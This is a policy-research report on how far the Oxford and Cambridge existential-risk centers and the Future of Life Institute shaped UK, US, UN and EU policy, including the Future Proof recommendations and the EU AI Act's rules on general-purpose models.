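In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which assigns duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organization RAND, attribute the law to the seriousness of global catastrophic and existential risks. Their report covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

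The concept is in the title of a statute, so this is a policy change as well as a mention. The wording could also reflect FHI's influence. FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, and Bostrom co-edited a book with almost the same title as the Act. Sandberg counts both among the institute's key early achievements, because they brought a field of research together.

The phrase may well have come to Washington from Oxford. But once a term is in general use, people can pick it up without knowing who made it popular, and most of the hazards on RAND's list had worried governments long before FHI existed. The shared phrase is a reason to look for a draft of the bill, an email or an interview showing where its drafters got the concept, but the connection can't be established without such evidence.

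### What Canadian officials thought of the centers

Officials rarely say in print how much influence they think a research center has. One exception is a Government of Canada (2023) paper, which listed the prominence of FHI and CSER among the reasons existential risks "will be part of the agenda in international fora," such as the UN's planned 2024 summit on the future.

This is unusually direct evidence of agenda-setting. Canadian officials had no grant to win and no obvious reason to flatter two British universities. But they also mentioned the fame of the concept's founders, endorsements from technology billionaires and the support of effective altruism, so we can't tell from their statement how much the centers contributed by themselves. The statement was also a prediction about an upcoming meeting.

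The same Government of Canada paper warned of growing skepticism about existential risk, its philosophical foundations and the motives of some of its best-known supporters. The centers were prominent enough for officials to discuss, but some of that discussion was unfriendly. Someone who only counted mentions would record this passage as a success for both centers.

### Counting the mentions

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, a very large collection of UN documents, for mentions of existential risks. They found 97, and 67 of them (69%) were about nuclear war. Other existential risks, and existential risk as a general category, hardly appeared.

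The UN has discussed nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so the 67 mentions of nuclear war are weak evidence of influence by centers founded in 2005 or later. That leaves 30 mentions for every other risk and for the category as a whole, and the centers may have had nothing to do with those. Bostrom was at the United Nations in October 2015, according to a photograph in Sandberg's history, but his visit did not lead to many documents that Boyd and Wilson could find.

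Boyd and Wilson interpreted the low numbers as neglect. They urged member states to deal with AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes much as they already deal with nuclear war and asteroids. Their conclusion is reasonable, though a low count doesn't always mean neglect. UN agencies could do a great deal to prevent pandemics without ever describing one as an existential risk. A search for broader phrases such as "existential threat" would also bring in speeches about rising seas or hostile neighbors, which would raise the total without showing more interest in human extinction.

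A single count also can't show whether attention is rising. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the search with the same terms and compare equal periods before and after a center became active. The 2020 result is most useful as a baseline. It predates ChatGPT and most of the pandemic's effects on UN documents, so a new count would probably be higher, but it would be hard to determine why.

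In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic bibliometric (statistical) analysis of the field's publications. They found that research on global catastrophic and existential risk had grown considerably over two decades. This growth in what researchers write for one another is an achievement of a kind, since officials who want advice need experts to ask, but it is not evidence that any government has read the work.

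The amount of research may even be an obstacle for officials. CSER (2020) reported that 51 people had screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months of a project to keep a bibliography of the field up to date. It used crowdsourcing and machine learning because there was more research than its own researchers could easily review. A civil servant who has an afternoon to prepare a minister for a debate won't be able to review it either, and will probably call someone instead.

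Counting parliamentary debates can overstate a center's influence when the speakers include its own founders. When the House of Lords discussed its select committee's AI report in November 2018, Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, called the report "timely and balanced" and said that AI was still "at the baby stage" compared with what its proponents expected. Because Rees co-founded CSER, his speech is evidence that the center had a voice in Parliament, but not that interest there was growing.

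In July 2023, Lord Ravensdale opened a debate on advanced AI and its risks by saying that it was "not just my debate," according to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament. Several other peers who belong to no party had proposed the same topic, which is better evidence that interest had spread. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months earlier, and many people who had never heard of CSER were asking the same questions.

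The third debate, in January 2026, was also about the risks of AI. Hansard (2026) records Lord Colgrain calling national security "perhaps the most pressing issue" and giving deepfake images and fraud as examples of how people misuse AI. Those are serious problems but not existential risks. A search for speeches about "AI risk" would return his speech along with warnings about human extinction.

### Why a rising count can mislead

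A rise in mentions of existential risk in a parliament does not by itself show that a research center had any influence. Suppose these mentions rose from 10 a year to 40, while mentions of AI of every kind rose from 500 to 2,000. A center could truthfully report that its subject had become four times as common, but existential risk would have stayed at 2% of the total. The obvious explanation would be that politicians were talking more about AI in general, perhaps because their constituents had started using it, though the center might still have helped.

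Disasters have the same effect. Officials would probably have cited even a mediocre 2019 paper on pandemics more often in 2020, after COVID-19 spread. The center that published it may deserve credit for having something ready, as Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests, but officials looking for help in a crisis may cite whatever they find first.

A popular idea may also be widely misunderstood. The most famous number from FHI's circle is probably the estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced it in an Oxford program on future technology that began in 2011. Sandberg describes the claim as "widely cited (and misunderstood)." If a minister repeats it as a forecast that 47% of workers will lose their jobs, the minister misinforms the public even though Oxford gains a mention.

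Advice can also have an effect without being cited. On 21 January 2020, the parliamentary group for future generations and Parliament's science office held a briefing for MPs on why government departments find it hard to coordinate against biological threats. CSER's Catherine Rhodes and Lord Browne spoke. Britain confirmed its first cases of COVID-19 ten days later. The briefing was closed, so a search of public documents would miss it.

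CSER reported that four of its researchers had presented at the annual conference of the Defence Ministry's think tank seven weeks before the briefing. Citation counts are unlikely to include either event. Neither event proves influence, since an MP can listen and do nothing. But one well-timed conversation with the official responsible for a decision could easily matter more than ten citations in reports the official doesn't read.

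For this reason, an evaluator should also work backward from a decision by asking the people who drafted the policy what they had read, whom they had called and what they had already decided by then. This takes much longer than searching a database, and officials may forget details or exaggerate their own role. But it could reveal an adviser whom nobody cited, or show that a cited report arrived when the work was almost finished, as the *Malicious Use* report did.

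## Which recommendations from the Oxford and Cambridge centers did governments adopt and carry out?

Governments adopted several of the centers' recommendations, usually in a weaker form. Britain lengthened the period over which it assesses many risks and set up new bodies for AI and biological security. But ministers did not create the powerful chief risk officer role the centers wanted, and a bill on the welfare of future generations failed.

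### The *Future Proof* report

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made 19 recommendations for the British government to carry out within a year. Toby Ord worked at FHI, while Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran CLTR and were affiliates of CSER. The report estimated that ten of the recommendations would together cost about £53 million a year, two-thirds of it for computing power, plus a one-off £3 million.

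The report covers "extreme risks," which include both global catastrophic and existential risks. It focuses on biological threats and AI because its writers thought nuclear war and climate change already received more attention.

Some of what *Future Proof* recommended was already under way. In March 2021, three months before it came out, the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. In that review, the government promised a national resilience strategy and made red-teaming, in which critics look for flaws in a plan, a priority for reform. It had also announced a new look at its biological security strategy. Ord and colleagues acknowledged all of this and asked the government to go further. So a later policy that resembles one of their recommendations may only be something the government had already planned.

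The report was well received. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that a minister, Penny Mordaunt, had spoken of the need to understand the full range of threats, including existential risks, but this was only a mention.

### Biological security

The first biological recommendation was to make a single body responsible for natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Ord and colleagues preferred a new National Centre for Biosecurity, but the government had not accepted a similar center that a parliamentary committee proposed in December 2020. They therefore suggested that ministers give the job to the new UK Health Security Agency, as an easier alternative.

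The government partly adopted the recommendation. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* of June 2023 covered all three kinds of threat and gave one minister the lead, but the government did not create the center, and several departments kept their own responsibilities.

In the same strategy, the government announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring officials together with scientists and companies. *Future Proof* had proposed a "Biosecurity Leadership Council" for the same purpose, and this is one of the closest matches between the report and later policy. But the shared name is weak evidence of influence, because Ord and colleagues had suggested modeling the council on Britain's existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, and officials could have done the same without reading the report.

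They also wanted companies that make DNA to order to check every order for dangerous pathogens, since a customer could otherwise buy the genetic material needed to build a virus. If the companies' own rules left gaps, they wanted the government to push for regulation. The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it was voluntary. This is a serious weakness because a customer with something to hide can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

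The last biological proposal was a £3 million prize for software to help doctors use metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, so it can detect a virus nobody was looking for. Ord and colleagues estimated the cost at about £100 a sample. In November 2024 the government announced that it would extend this kind of testing from a London hospital to other parts of the health service. Strictly, the recommendation failed, because the government used a partnership with a sequencing company instead of a prize, but patients may get much of the benefit the prize was meant to produce.

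### Artificial intelligence

On AI, the government eventually did far more than Ord and colleagues had recommended in their report. They had proposed spending £600,000 a year for officials to monitor progress in the field. In 2023 the government gave a new AI taskforce an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, which requires much more expertise than following the research literature.

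Jade Leung, who contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, later became the institute's chief technology officer, so someone from the centers' network helped carry out the policy. Her role does not establish that ministers got the idea from the report, and by 2023 the release of ChatGPT had given them another reason to act.

The most expensive recommendation was for £35 million a year of free or subsidized computing power for research on AI safety and for socially useful applications. Many university researchers could not afford the computers on which companies were developing AI. In 2023 the British government announced an AI Research Resource, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened in 2025. Safety researchers share it with people in many other fields, but *Future Proof* had also proposed a broad fund. The idea was not unique to the centers, as Ord and colleagues pointed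 out that the United States was already studying something similar.

On nuclear weapons, Britain made a narrower promise than Ord and colleagues had recommended in their report. They wanted the government to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear forces and carry their communications, because automation could make an accidental launch more likely. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise and still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders. Bad advice from AI could then contribute to an accidental launch, even if a person made the final decision.

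They also proposed a Defence Software Safety Authority, costing £5 million a year, to regulate AI in military systems. Its rules would take the form of a Joint Service Publication, which the Ministry of Defence uses to instruct its own staff. The ministry published one on dependable AI in November 2024 but did not set up the separate regulator.

### How Britain assesses risk

The government assesses threats to the country in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. Hilton, from the parliamentary group for future generations, contributed the risk management chapter of *Future Proof*. The chapter argued that the classified assessment tended to exclude unlikely risks and those further in the future. COVID-19 had also exposed an underestimate in the most recent register, which had put the possible death toll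 from a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100 people.

Hilton had started work on this problem before *Future Proof*. The parliamentary group counted two early successes. In April 2020 the House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on risk planning, and in March 2021 the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment. In between, Hilton and his colleague Caroline Baylon wrote a paper on the lessons of the pandemic. More than 32 parliamentarians came to its online launch in February 2021, along with senior civil servants from the Cabinet Office, according to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021).

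The House of Lords committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in 2021. Its members included Rees and Lord Browne, who both had ties to CSER and had written endorsements for *Future Proof* six months before the committee finished. The centers therefore had supporters inside the inquiry, which was better for them than being invited to give evidence. But this also means the committee's conclusions were not an entirely independent endorsement of the centers' ideas.

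The committee's recommendations partly differed from the centers'. According to *Preparing for extreme risks*, PreventionWeb's summary of the inquiry, the peers wanted the government to rely less on forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience, so that the country could cope with disasters nobody had predicted. *Future Proof* put more weight on identifying extreme risks and assigning each one to a particular department. Resilience First (2021), a group that works on how organizations cope with shocks, shared the peers' doubts about prediction, calling it "a false art." The two approaches can work together, since a hospital's spare capacity is useful in many kinds of crisis, but they would lead officials to spend a limited budget differently.

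In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the committee's report and welcomed its recommendations. This wording committed them to very little, because they could agree with the spirit of the report and still reject every specific proposal in it.

The promised review of risk assessment went ahead. By September 2021, as Resilience First noted, the government was reviewing its method with the Royal Academy of Engineering. One result, visible in the *National Risk Register* of August 2023, is that officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. They still assess deliberate attacks over two years.

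The change has a modest effect on rare events. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening at least once in two years and a 4.9% chance in five. But the longer period raises the figures for other hazards too, so it does little by itself to move a rare disaster up the list. It helps more with growing risks, because officials can no longer ignore something they expect to become dangerous in year four. Five years is still short for planning against events that may happen once in several centuries.

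In July 2025 the government also published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which build up slowly. This partly addressed the complaint that official assessments left out the more distant future.

Sam Hilton reviewed these reforms in December 2025. He found "noticeable improvements" in risk assessment and "some improvements" in accountability, and called the changes incremental. He added that more might have happened out of public view. Hilton was judging the results of his own work, which gave him a reason to be generous, but his verdict is modest and the official documents support it. He had feared that the reforms would fade once he stopped working on them, but he found that other organizations had continued to press for them.

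### A chief risk officer

The longest recommendation in *Future Proof* was about responsibility, because better assessments are of little use if no one has to act on them. Ord and colleagues proposed spending £8.3 million a year on "three lines of defence," a system that many companies use. FHI published the details in *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021).

- Units of two to six civil servants would manage extreme risks inside the relevant departments. One unit might deal only with the electrical grid.
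- A chief risk officer would lead a new office at the center of government. The officer could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response.
- An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would check the government's work and report to Parliament. An endowment would ideally pay for it, so that ministers couldn't easily cut its budget.

The writers admitted that a new institution might become isolated from the rest of government, but thought the risk was worth taking because, without a chief risk officer, nobody had overall responsibility and urgent business kept taking priority over rare dangers. As a cheaper alternative, they suggested that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, could take over the third line.

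CSER tried to get these ideas into the government's planned resilience strategy. Its experts answered the call for evidence, and in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* the center's allies urged ministers to make extreme risks central to the plan. The government had promised the strategy for 2021 but missed that date, and in summer 2022 the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that an update promised for that spring had still not appeared.

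The British government adopted a weaker version of the proposal in its *Resilience Framework*, published in December 2022. It announced a Head of Resilience and a yearly statement to Parliament on the country's preparedness. The new official would set standards and encourage departments to follow them, but could not make a minister deal with a neglected risk. The proposed chief risk officer was meant mainly to have that power. The framework also left out the independent institute.

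Ord and colleagues also recommended a change to the Treasury's *Green Book*, which tells officials how to compare a policy's costs and benefits. Officials reduce the value of future benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, so a benefit worth £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Half a percentage point of that rate is "pure time preference," a preference for having benefits sooner simply because they are sooner. Ord and colleagues considered this unfair to future generations and wanted to set it at zero, which would lower the total rate to 3% and make the same benefit count as about £41.

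That would have been a small change for most policies. For catastrophic risk, the more important request was that the Treasury admit its formula doesn't work for disasters large enough to shrink the whole economy. At the end of 2025 the standard rate was still 3.5%.

### The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

Lord Bird's bill would have required public bodies to set goals for the country's long-term wellbeing and publish assessments of how their decisions would affect future generations. It would also have created a UK commission to represent those generations, a role that a commissioner already had in Wales. The bill was mostly about wellbeing in general, but one of its supporters, the MP Wera Hobhouse, told Parliament that it would also make each new government publish a risk assessment covering the next 25 years. This requirement was probably the most useful part of the bill for anyone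 worried about extreme risks.

The first version of the bill dates from January 2020 (UK Parliament, 2020). In March the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. Bird and the parliamentary group then rewrote it to appeal to the Conservative majority. Among other changes, they dropped a duty on companies to consider the country's wellbeing and replaced a single commissioner with a commission.

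Parliament's records support the CSER guide's account that the bill ran out of time. Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) records that the Lords passed it on 4 February 2022. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) shows that it reached the Commons four days later and never became law. The session ended on 28 April, and unfinished bills of this kind lapse when a session ends.

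The bill did run out of time, but it was further from passing than that suggests. It was a private member's bill rather than a government one, and Brian and Hilton, who worked on the campaign, described such bills as "mostly campaigning devices" that rarely become law. The Attorney General's office had also replied to a letter from the bill's supporters by listing concerns about it and suggesting that existing arrangements were good enough. Because the government was unconvinced, a few more weeks would probably not have changed the outcome.

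The Conservative MP Simon Fell introduced a parallel bill in the Commons in June 2021, but it did not complete its passage either (Parallel Parliament, *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22*, 2021). Bird brought a new version of his own bill, dated 8 July 2022 (UK Parliament, 2022), to the Lords, but it also failed to become law.

The campaign did not change the law, but it was much better at getting attention. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters, and 16 parliamentarians then signed a letter to the prime minister. Brian and Hilton also counted 266 media items about a related report on the public's appetite for long-term thinking. The group's small staff spent about a quarter of their time on the bill over 13 months, which was time well spent if measured by the number of politicians who heard about future generations.

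### The Scottish commissioner

The parliamentary group had more early success in Scotland. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, became interested in the bill after one of the group's events. The group's staff introduced her to the Welsh commissioner and helped her draft a resolution for her party, which runs the Scottish government. Brian and Hilton report that the party's conference passed it by a large majority. The staff then brought Whitford together with charities, including Oxfam Scotland, to build support for putting the idea in the party's election manifesto.

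By May 2021 the Scottish government was planning a Future Generations Commissioner. Brian and Hilton counted this as a policy win and estimated that the group achieved one important win for roughly every £35,000 it spent. That would be very cheap if the wins had lasted.

In his 2025 review, Hilton found "minimal progress" on the plan. Ministers were considering ways to give future generations more weight in policy without a new law, and he thought a commissioner was still possible but somewhat unlikely. The Scottish government's commitment would have counted as a success to a reader of the 2021 report, but the government had still not kept it four years later. Hilton concluded that a government commitment is not itself a policy change.

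### The UN proposals

*Future Proof* also asked Britain to build support for a treaty on risks to humanity's future and to organize yearly meetings of chief risk officers from around the world. The meetings depended on Britain first appointing a chief risk officer, which it did not do.

A few months later, in September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed reforms to international cooperation. They included a special envoy for future generations, a declaration on their interests, a regular report on global risks and an "emergency platform" to bring governments and agencies together in a major crisis. The centers' part in these proposals is hard to determine. Ord had advised Guterres's office, according to Sandberg's history of FHI, and Brian and Hilton write that the parliamentary group had also advised the UN, but neither account identifies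 a proposal that changed as a result.

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the *Pact for the Future*. Near the beginning, they warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks." The subject had reached the summit, as Canadian officials had expected. The members also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which Guterres had wanted.

UN members were more cautious about new institutions. In the declaration, they took note of the proposed envoy but did not create the post. They asked Guterres to propose procedures for the emergency platform and specified that the platform must not become a permanent body. This wording protects governments that worry a standing crisis office would give the UN power over decisions they want to make themselves.

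The UN produced a *Global Risk Report* in 2025, the clearest case of officials carrying out a 2021 proposal. The proposal was also among the easiest to accept, because a report does not require any government to act.

### An American law on global catastrophic risk

The United States went further than Britain in one respect by writing existential risk into law. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed it that December as part of a much larger defense law.

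The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. If the drafters took the term "existential risk" from FHI, they narrowed it, because FHI's definition also included a permanent collapse that some people survive.

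The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other parts of the government and then report to four congressional committees. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a separate analysis of the most worrying threats, and a forecast of whether the danger will grow in the next decade.

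The original bill was stronger. It would have required the president to set up an apparently permanent interagency committee within 90 days, with one of his senior representatives as co-chair (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022). Congress instead made two officials responsible for coordinating the work. This probably made the law easier to neglect, because officials in other departments are more likely to cooperate with someone who speaks for the president than with another agency.

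The first report was due by 23 December 2023. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for the department to help them meet the requirement. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024) announced the resulting study by Willis and colleagues as new, about ten months after the deadline. The next report is not due for another decade. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI will be out of date long before then.

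The study shows that officials carried out the assessment. The law also requires them to add a plan for catastrophes to each of the government's main emergency plans, and to explain how they would meet people's basic needs if several kinds of infrastructure failed for a long time. This planning could help survivors more than an estimate of the risk, but a published assessment does not prove that officials have done it.

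None of the three centers has a documented role in the law. The Senate committee's report on the bill cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, and the government's own National Intelligence Council, but not FHI, CSER or FLI. CSER may have had an indirect influence, since the University of Cambridge claimed in its case study that CSER had influenced the Global Challenges Foundation, but a footnote to the foundation's work is weak evidence that CSER influenced the senators.

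Lobbying records don't establish a connection either. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills for one of FLI's lobbying contracts, but not this one. A different group did lobby on it, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*. One of that group's lobbyists had worked at FEMA and on assignment to the Senate committee that handled the bill. People with such experience may have influenced the bill's wording more than any academic center did, but the records list only the bills they lobbied on, not what they asked for.

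Peters gave a more ordinary reason for supporting the bill, one that didn't depend on a theory about humanity's long-term potential. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, he said the bill would improve national security and help people in Michigan, his home state, get what they needed after a disaster.

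### Asks and outcomes

The last column of this table shows how far each idea got, regardless of who deserves the credit. The UN and American proposals came from officials and legislators, not from the centers.

| Proposal | What happened | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|
| UK: one body for all biological threats | One strategy and a lead minister, but no new center | Adoption, in a weaker form |
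| UK: Biosecurity Leadership Council | The government announced one in 2023 | Commitment |
| UK: compulsory screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance in 2024 | Adoption, in a weaker form |
| UK: official monitoring of AI progress | The AI Security Institute, with far more money than proposed | Implementation |
| UK: free computing power for researchers | The AI Research Resource | Implementation |
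| UK: no AI in nuclear command systems | A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | Commitment, in a narrower form |
| UK: better assessment of extreme risks | A five-year period for accidents and natural hazards | Implementation, in part |
| UK: chief risk officer and independent institute | A Head of Resilience without power over ministers; no institute | Adoption, in a weaker form |
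| UK: lower discount rate | Still 3.5% at the end of 2025 | None |
| UK: Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill | Passed the Lords but not the Commons | Mention |
| Scotland: Future Generations Commissioner | Planned in 2021 and stalled by 2025 | Commitment |
| UN: envoy for future generations | Member states noted the proposal in 2024 | Mention |
| UN: regular report on global risks | First report in 2025 | Implementation |
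| US: assessment of global catastrophic risk | Required by law in 2022 and published in 2024 | Implementation |
| US: plans for meeting basic needs after a catastrophe | Required by the same law | Adoption |

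## Did the Future of Life Institute change the law or mainly the debate?

FLI probably helped change one important law, the European Union's AI Act, though it had many allies and lost on its most distinctive demands. Its best-known campaign, a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause, got far more attention, but no government did what the letter asked.

### The gap in the first draft

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and set few requirements for the rest. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes how hard it is to fit general-purpose AI into a scheme based on each system's "intended purpose."

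General-purpose AI can do many tasks, so it has no single intended purpose. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Under the proposal, OpenAI might have had few duties, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI in the AI Act* called this a major loophole.

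### What FLI asked for, and when

FLI noticed the problem early. It had already commented on the Commission's white paper, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. It then published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, less than four months after the proposal. The paper warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3," as quoted in reading notes from Utrecht, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*. FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, rather than a short list of stated purposes. This was a broad request to cover general-purpose AI. FLI gave few practical details, according to a second set of notes, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*.

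National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, where a different country chairs the talks every six months. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, then the chair, circulated a draft with a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. FLI had asked for the law to cover such AI almost four months earlier.

Article 52a brought general-purpose systems into the text, but it did the opposite of what FLI wanted. The summary in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) says that selling or using such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) adds that the law would still apply when someone combined a general-purpose system with a high-risk application.

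FLI answered with draft articles of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, it proposed three:

- Article 4a would make developers meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, inform their customers, keep checking for new risks and register their systems.
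- Article 4b would require an outside body to check each system before it went on sale.
- Article 4c would make a company that adapted a system for a high-risk use share responsibility with the original developer.

FLI took its definition of general-purpose AI almost word for word from the preamble to the Slovenian presidency's draft, including the list of examples from speech recognition to translation. If that list had stayed in the final law, anyone searching for matching phrases would have credited FLI with the presidency's words. FLI also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of its proposal.

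France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, and that May it circulated a text with new Articles 4a to 4c on general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022). FLI had used the same three article numbers in its proposals two months earlier. The match shows that FLI was following the drafting closely, but it does not show whether FLI influenced the French text. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), also from May, reported that the French were considering moving Article 52a to 4a, and FLI may have known of this plan in March and numbered its proposals to fit.

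In FLI's version, Article 4c spread responsibility to more companies, but in the text the governments eventually agreed on, it let a developer avoid its duties by telling customers not to use the system for anything high-risk.

FLI kept up the pressure through the summer. In the article *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI researcher Risto Uuk argued that the Council's first compromise still failed to address the harms these systems caused. In August the Future of Life Institute (2022) updated its May paper, keeping the same definition.

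By September 2022 the governments' draft had changed enough to alarm software companies. Their trade association, BSA, objected that a new Czech compromise would require all general-purpose AI, whatever its risk, to comply with most of the Act before going on the market. BSA opposed the change and had no reason to flatter FLI, so its complaint is useful evidence.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the Council agreed on its position, which included the articles on general-purpose AI. Governments had already gone from excluding these systems to covering them, so ChatGPT's release can't explain that change, though it can explain why the subject became so prominent in 2023.

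People who followed the negotiations seem to have thought FLI mattered. A news.am summary of a Politico article reported that most agreed FLI had been effective in Brussels, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. This is better evidence than FLI's own statement that it helped shape the Act, but it doesn't show which clause FLI changed.

### From ChatGPT to Articles 51 to 55

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call it the first draft to take full account of the new systems. Parliament's text added a separate category for foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt for their own products. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text, and FLI sent them its requests in July.

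The rules were nearly dropped that autumn, when Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models and relying on voluntary codes of conduct. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, officials from the three countries had met technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation, and the German economy minister afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation."

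In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that companies could ignore a voluntary code whenever it became inconvenient, as X had done when it left the EU's code on disinformation. FLI also argued that developers make choices about data and design that customers cannot undo later. It noted that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 businesses, had complained about leaving the burden on companies that build applications. Citing the alliance was shrewd, since the three governments presumably wanted to protect European companies.

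The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the law the following March by 523 votes to 46. The Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, mainly in five articles:

- Articles 51 and 52 single out models with "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.
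- Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.
- Article 54 makes developers outside the EU appoint a representative there.
- Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

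The Act does not use the term "existential risk," but its preamble lists chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and problems in keeping AI under human control, among the systemic risks. FLI had barely raised these in its 2022 papers on the Act, which were mostly about biased systems and the burden on small European companies. It mentioned chemical and biological weapons in July 2023. FLI had found that it could ask for useful rules without asking anyone to share its worry about extinction.

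### Scoring FLI's requests

Preference attainment measures influence by comparing what a group asked for with the final text. The method suits *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, July 2023) because its requests were specific, often naming the article to be changed and supplying new wording. The table gives one point for a request that the EU adopted, half a point for one it partly adopted and nothing for one it refused.

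| FLI's request | Position before the final talks | Enacted law | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definition of general-purpose AI that includes foundation models and generative AI | The Council had one category; Parliament had two | One category, with no separate one for foundation models | Adopted: 1 |
| Duties for the original developer of any general-purpose system | Parliament had detailed duties, but for foundation models | Documentation for most models; testing and risk reduction only for those with systemic risk | Partly adopted: ½ |
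| Checks by developers on who their customers are and what they do with the system | In neither text | No such duty | Refused: 0 |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | The Council relied on developers' internal checks | Developers evaluate their own models | Refused: 0 |
| No exemption for developers who tell customers to avoid high-risk uses | The Council had the exemption | The exemption is gone from the rules for general-purpose models | Adopted: 1 |
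| An independent AI Office | Parliament had proposed an office | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted: ½ |

FLI scores three out of six, or 50%, but the figure depends on how one divides the requests. Brakel and Uuk put customer checks under the same heading as developers' other duties. Merging those two rows into one worth half a point would raise the score to three out of five, or 60%. Weighting the requests by importance would also change the score, because outside assessment would have burdened developers far more than a definition.

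Some of the judgments are also debatable. FLI's definition included the phrase "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks," and the Act's includes "a wide range of distinct tasks." The similarity may not show FLI's influence, because FLI described its definition as a combination of the Council's and Parliament's texts. FLI had also wanted the rules to cover open-source systems. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating text from two days before the deal, exempted open-source models from most of the rules, and the enacted law kept a narrower exemption.

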